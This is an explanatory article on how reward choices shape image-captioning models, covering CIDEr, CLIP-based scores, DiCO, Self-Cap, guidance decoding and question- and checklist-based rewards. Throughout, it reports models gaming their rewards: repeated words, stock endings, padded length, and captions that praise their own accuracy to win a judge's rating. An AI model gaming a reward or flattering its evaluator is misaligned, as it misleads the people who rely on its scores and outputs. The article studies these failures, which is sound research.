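CIDEr training could have produced faulty captions because it compared captions with human references, or because it optimized a score that measures only part of what makes a caption good. Rewards calculated from the image help to separate these causes. Models trained on them wrote more specific captions, so the references do seem to have encouraged plain ones. But the models also learned to repeat words, add meaningless endings or write at great length, so removing the references did not stop them from exploiting the score.

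### How CLIP scores a caption

OpenAI's CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the web, so that an image's numbers would be closer to those of its own text than to those of other texts. CLIPScore, often written CLIP-S, is based on the cosine between the two lists:

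$$\text{CLIP-S}(I, c) = 2.5 \, \max\left(\cos(f(I), g(c)), \, 0\right),$$

where $f(I)$ stands for the image and $g(c)$ for the caption. Human captions on COCO average about 0.78, which corresponds to a cosine of only 0.31.

The formula contains no reference captions, so it doesn't reward a caption for matching what most annotators wrote. A correct detail can raise the score even if no annotator mentioned it. Details that set an image apart should help most, because CLIP was trained to distinguish the text that matches an image from other texts.

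CLIP is much less sensitive to grammar than CIDEr, whose longer n-grams reward well-formed phrases. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that CLIP treats a caption almost as an unordered collection of words.

### More specific captions and worse grammar

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer captioner with several rewards. They used cross-entropy training for 15 passes, then self-critical training for another 25.

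They also built a test set called FineCapEval. For each of 1,000 images, five people wrote phrases describing the background, the objects and the relations between them. The last three columns of the table show recall, which is roughly the percentage of the words in these phrases that the captions contained. The other columns show results on the COCO test images.

| Training | CIDEr | R@1 | Background | Objects | Relations |
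|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

With CLIP-S as the only reward, R@1 was twice as high as with CIDEr and well above the 29.5 for human captions. The retrieval model was also a version of CLIP, so the higher score does not show that people could match the captions to images more easily. Luo and colleagues had found that a retrieval model did better with machine captions than with human ones, while people did much worse with the machine captions.

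FineCapEval is a more independent test. The CLIP reward helped most with backgrounds and added little for objects, where CIDEr training had already brought a large improvement. However, recall does not penalize wrong or superfluous words, so it favours long captions.

Many of the captions from models trained on CLIP-S alone were barely English. One for a picture of an airport ended with "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

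Cho and colleagues therefore added a grammar score $g(c)$ between 0 and 1. They made faulty captions by repeating, deleting, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in COCO references, and trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell the faulty captions from the originals. The new reward was

$$R(I, c) = \text{CLIP-S}(I, c) + 2 \, g(c).$$

Grammar strongly affects this sum. Training on CLIP-S alone raised the average CLIP-S by only 0.10 over cross-entropy training, while a caption that clearly fails the grammar test loses up to 2. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which still mentions a detail that the CIDEr-trained model left out. R@1 fell to 35.8 but stayed far above its level under CIDEr training.

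Training thus used human captions again, as examples of good grammar. The reward still did not compare a caption with the references for its own image, so it did not penalize unusual details the way CIDEr does.

Ten people per image compared captions from different models for 50 images from a web collection. They preferred the model trained with CLIP-S and grammar to the CIDEr-trained one in 51% of votes, the reverse in 31%, and saw no difference in 18%. The lead was largest for backgrounds, at 54% to 25%. The CLIP-S and grammar model had a smaller overall lead over the cross-entropy model, at 49% to 42%. People may therefore have liked the cross-entropy captions at least as much as the CIDEr-trained ones, although nobody compared these two directly and 50 images is a small sample.

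### Self-critical training on CLIP-based scores

*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) studied how captions change as this kind of training continues. It used PAC-S as well as CLIP-S. PAC-S is a similar score from a version of CLIP retrained on cleaner data, including captions written by people and by a captioning model.

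One paper shows captions generated after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps with PAC-S as the reward. After 10,000 steps, the caption for a rainy street was understandable but mentioned people walking twice. After 100,000, it ended "outside rainy wall with buildings outside surface poles surface poles". For four of the five pictures (a street, a game of frisbee, a motorcycle and a pizza), the last caption had "surface poles" at or near the end. The model had learned a stock ending, much as CIDEr-trained models had learned to end captions in "with a".

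Moratelli and colleagues proposed a different training method called DiCO (Direct CLIP-based Optimization). The table compares it with SCST using the same captioner and image encoder. The rows for cross-entropy, CIDEr and Self-Cap come from the group's other 2024 paper, which proposes Self-Cap, a learned reward. A separate classifier judged whether the captions were grammatical.

| Training | CIDEr | R@1 | Repeated words per caption | Grammatical |
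|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 112.4 | 24.8 | 1.5 | – |
| SCST with CIDEr | 129.0 | 25.7 | 1.4 | – |
| SCST with CLIP-S | 1.1 | 43.4 | 11.2 | 3.9% |
| SCST with PAC-S | 40.7 | 50.0 | 5.1 | 73.3% |
| DiCO with CLIP-S | 81.7 | 46.3 | 1.9 | 94.8% |
| DiCO with PAC-S | 84.8 | 52.9 | 1.9 | 96.4% |
| SCST with Self-Cap | 81.4 | 47.1 | 2.6 | – |

SCST's results would have been even worse after longer training. For each method, the researchers kept the version of the model that scored best on a variant of the reward that also uses reference captions. For SCST with PAC-S, that version came from the first pass through the data, and the captions got worse after that.

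### How DiCO learns from ranked captions

DiCO starts from the aim of earning a high reward $r$ without moving far from the cross-entropy model $p_0$. The aim is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The ideal solution has a known form:

$$p^*(c \mid I) \propto p_0(c \mid I) \, \exp\left( \frac{r(c, I)}{\beta} \right).$$

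Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(c, I) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(c \mid I)}{p_0(c \mid I)} + \text{a constant for the image}.$$

The constant cancels when two captions of the same image are compared. The change in a caption's probability since the start of training can therefore replace its reward, and the captioner can learn directly from rankings. The derivation follows direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on human preferences.

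For each image, the captioner generates five captions by beam search. CLIP-S or PAC-S picks the best one, $c^+$, and the other four count as losers. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c^+ \mid I)}{p_0(c^+ \mid I)} - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{4} \gamma_i \log \frac{p_\theta(c_i \mid I)}{p_0(c_i \mid I)} \right),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that score further below the winner. With the published settings, a loser that is another 0.01 behind gets about 20 times the weight.

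At the start all the ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.2, doubling the winner's probability and halving those of the losers lowers the loss to 0.56. The updates weaken as the winner gains on the losers, falling to about 40% of their initial strength once it has gained a factor of 1,000. SCST does not compare probabilities with those of the starting model.

Higher values of $\beta$ kept CIDEr above 100 but gave lower CLIP-S and PAC-S scores. The number of losers per image also affected the scores. With a larger image encoder, the cross-entropy model had a CIDEr of 126.6 and an R@1 of 27.7. DiCO with PAC-S had a CIDEr of 109.5 and an R@1 of 41.4 with one loser, and a CIDEr of 89.1 and an R@1 of 50.9 with four. Using one loser therefore gave most of the improvement in R@1 with less than half of the loss in CIDEr.

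Moratelli and colleagues also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method widely used for language models. With CLIP-S or PAC-S as the reward, CIDEr fell to about 2, and the rewarded score also ended below its starting level. A reward model trained on about 50,000 human-rated captions did not work well either, with a CIDEr of 57.9 and an R@1 of 24.7. The researchers suspect there were too few ratings.

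More than 50 people then compared captions from DiCO, trained on PAC-S, with those of seven other systems. They judged which caption was more helpful to someone who cannot see the image and which was more correct. Ties counted as half a vote for each side. Against DiCO, SCST with PAC-S won 44.6% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 40.6% for correctness. Cho and colleagues' model with the CLIP reward alone won only 11.2% and 17.9%, though it also used an older image encoder. BLIP-2, a much larger model, did about as well as DiCO.

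DiCO leads SCST by less in these votes than one might expect from their CIDEr scores (89.1 against 51.1). People probably forgave some repetition if the caption described the picture well. The study did not include the same captioner trained on CIDEr, so it does not show which of the two kinds of reward produces captions that people prefer.

### DiCO with CIDEr as the reward

Moratelli and colleagues also ran DiCO with CIDEr as the score, which keeps the references and changes only the optimization method. SCST reached a CIDEr of 143.3 and DiCO between 143.5 and 144.2, depending on $\beta$. SPICE rose from 23.2 with SCST to at least 24.4 with DiCO.

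Three of the SCST model's printed captions are cut off. Two read "Four containers of food with carrots and a" and "A city street with traffic lights and a", and the third ends with "on a". All six printed DiCO captions are complete.

The formula behind DiCO suggests why. If the starting model gives one caption 10,000 times the probability of another, the less likely one needs an extra reward of 9.2$\beta$ to become equally likely. After cross-entropy training, captions that stop after "a" are extremely unlikely, so a small advantage in reward should not make them common. The paper does not count dangling endings or explain whether the reward included the end token, and six chosen examples are weak evidence. But the examples fit the earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that limiting what the model can sample removes these endings without changing the reward.

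### Training the reward on the captioner's mistakes

In the group's other paper, Moratelli and colleagues kept SCST and changed the reward. They first trained captioners with CLIP-S and PAC-S as rewards until the captioners produced typical faulty captions. They then retrained CLIP on COCO images, each with one human caption as the correct match and two of these faulty captions as wrong ones. They used the retrained CLIP, called Self-Cap, as the reward for a new captioner.

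Real mistakes worked much better than artificial ones. When the researchers made the wrong captions by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words, the resulting captioner scored 41.2 on CIDEr, hardly better than with plain PAC-S. With captions from the two faulty captioners, it scored 81.4. Adding the artificial mistakes to the real ones lowered the score to 60.4.

However, Self-Cap was not clearly better than Cho and colleagues' grammar score. With the older image encoder that both groups used, CIDEr was 72.0 for Self-Cap and 71.0 for the grammar score, but Self-Cap's captions had more repetition. A reward trained on known mistakes may also miss new ones that a later captioner learns to make.

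Typical faults under CLIP rewards include captions that stop too early, such as "a man playing with a cat in". A likely cause is CLIP's low sensitivity to grammar, since an unfinished phrase changes the score little if the caption already names the main objects. Matching n-grams in references cannot be the cause here. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) still describes CLIP-based rewards as highly susceptible to reward hacking, and attributes this to CLIP-like models' limited ability to judge how the parts of a description fit together.

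### Specific captions without a new reward

A captioning model can also become more specific without any reinforcement learning. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, trained a model with cross-entropy and hid the image in half of the training examples. The model could then estimate how likely a caption is both with and without the image. At test time they used classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, which favours captions with a high value of

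$$p(c) \left( \frac{p(c \mid I)}{p(c)} \right)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary probability of the caption given the image. Higher values favour words that are much more likely with the image than without it. Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.5 with the image and 0.05 without it, and "crane" 0.1 with the image and 0.001 without it. At $\gamma = 1$ it chooses "bird". At $\gamma = 2$ the values are 0.5² / 0.05 = 5 for "bird" and 0.1² / 0.001 = 10 for "crane", so it chooses "crane".

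The results for one model on COCO were:

| $\gamma$ | CIDEr | R@1 | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 126.1 | 26.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.2 | 124.1 | 31.3 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 113.2 | 36.6 | 9.4 |
| 2.0 | 78.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |
| 3.0 | 41.7 | 49.4 | 10.7 |
| 4.0 | 17.3 | 44.7 | 19.9 |

A guidance scale of 1.2 raises R@1 by almost 5 points and lowers CIDEr by only 2. Up to 2.0 the captions do not get longer, so the words themselves must be more informative. At 3.0 the model starts to produce repetitions and invented words such as "dingroomy". It was not trained to maximize a retrieval score, so pushing hard towards text that identifies the image can evidently damage language through decoding alone.

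Specific words can also be wrong. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the share of captions that named a breed rose from 1.9% without guidance to 42.4% at a guidance scale of 2.0. The named breed was correct 61.7% of the time without guidance and 58.5% of the time at 2.0. If each caption names at most one breed, guidance raised the share of captions with a correct breed from about 1% to 25% and the share with a wrong breed from under 1% to about 18%.

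When people answered both questions in one survey, they rated the ordinary captions slightly better (50.5% to 46.6%) and the guided captions at 2.0 more descriptive (52.7% to 45.8%). In separate surveys, neither difference was significant. People noticed little loss of quality even though CIDEr had fallen by almost 48 points.

Kornblith and colleagues slightly improved the tradeoff between CIDEr and R@1 by using a separate language model, given ten detailed captions as examples, to guide the wording. The captioner reached a CIDEr of 114.4 and an R@1 of 39.6, compared with 109.3 and 39.0 for ordinary guidance at 1.6. For a captioner trained only on web data, language-model guidance kept the grammar intact but led to invented details, such as a zebra in a picture of two elephants.

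### Rewarding captions that answer questions

Since 2025, much of the work on caption rewards has focused on large vision-language models, which write long descriptions. *CapRL* defines a good caption as one that lets a reader answer questions about an image without seeing it. A large model writes multiple-choice questions for each training image, and *CapRL* keeps only those that a smaller vision-language model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. During training, a text-only language model answers the questions from the caption alone, and its accuracy is the reward.

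CapRL trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 75,000 images and measured how well a language model could answer questions from its captions on a range of benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as with captions from the 72-billion-parameter version. This test closely resembles the reward, so it is weak evidence about other qualities of the captions.

In a second, more independent test, the researchers used the model to write new captions for a million images and trained other vision-language models on them. One of these models averaged 59.9 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 when trained on the existing captions of the same images.

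Some experiments also used other models to rate captions directly. One model gave short captions higher scores, and training on its scores shortened the captions until the output was only ":description". Another gave long captions higher scores, and the captioner learned to add long passages that had nothing to do with the image.

A model can exploit a reward based on question answering by writing longer captions, which are more likely to contain the answer to any given question. CapRL++, a 2026 extension of *CapRL* that also covers video, therefore adds a length reward that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,072. This should prevent extremely long captions, but it doesn't penalize a caption of several hundred words.

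### Checklists and model judges

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) replaced a judge's overall rating with a checklist for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also compares these descriptions with the one from the model in training and writes pass-or-fail checks for what that description missed or got wrong. Each check has a weight of 1 (minor), 2 (important) or 3 (critical). The reward is the weighted share of checks that a new caption passes. With one check of each weight, a caption that fails only the important one earns 4/6, or 0.67.

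This reward also depends on consensus, since a detail counts as correct only if at least three of the five models mention it. But the checks concern content, so the wording can differ. A correct detail that only one model mentions has no effect on the reward, whereas under CIDEr it would often lower it.

In pairwise comparisons by GPT-4.1, captions from the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap model beat those of the untrained model 70.8% of the time. Human experts also ranked the RubiCap model above the other systems they compared. Training on simple ratings from a model judge worked far worse. With a smaller captioner, training on ratings from 0 to 10 led to captions that contained praise for their own accuracy, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." These captions won only 7.8% of comparisons with those of the untrained model.

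Huang and colleagues found something similar in CapRL's captions. These often ended with a remark that the description should give a text-only model enough information to answer questions, which adds nothing about the picture.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, tested both approaches alongside their own. Their reward has three parts:

- Precision is the share of statements in the caption that are true and refer to something one could point to in the image, which excludes remarks about the caption itself.
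- Recall is the share of statements in a detailed reference caption that the new caption covers.
- A language model rates clarity, fluency and coherence. This part drops to zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference.

They normalize each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together. Otherwise a caption with 0.9 for precision and 0.3 for recall would get the same signal as one with 0.6 for both.

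The table shows results for the same 3-billion-parameter model trained in different ways. DCScore measures how correct and complete a description is, CaptionQA measures how well a language model can answer questions from it, and CapArena measures how well it does in preference judgments. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
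| None of these methods | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL did best by far on the test closest to its reward, but its captions were three times as long as before and did worse in preference judgments. RubiCap gained little here, though it had high win rates in Huang and colleagues' own tests. BalCapRL improved on all three measures, but each part of its reward resembles something one of the tests measures. Training on several qualities at once may therefore have made the captions better overall, or only better suited to these three benchmarks.

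*CCCaption* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has led to overly long descriptions and severe hallucination. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) warns that when a whole caption gets a single score, models can avoid inventing details by leaving out important real ones. It instead checks individual differences between captions' claims against the image and bases the reward on them.
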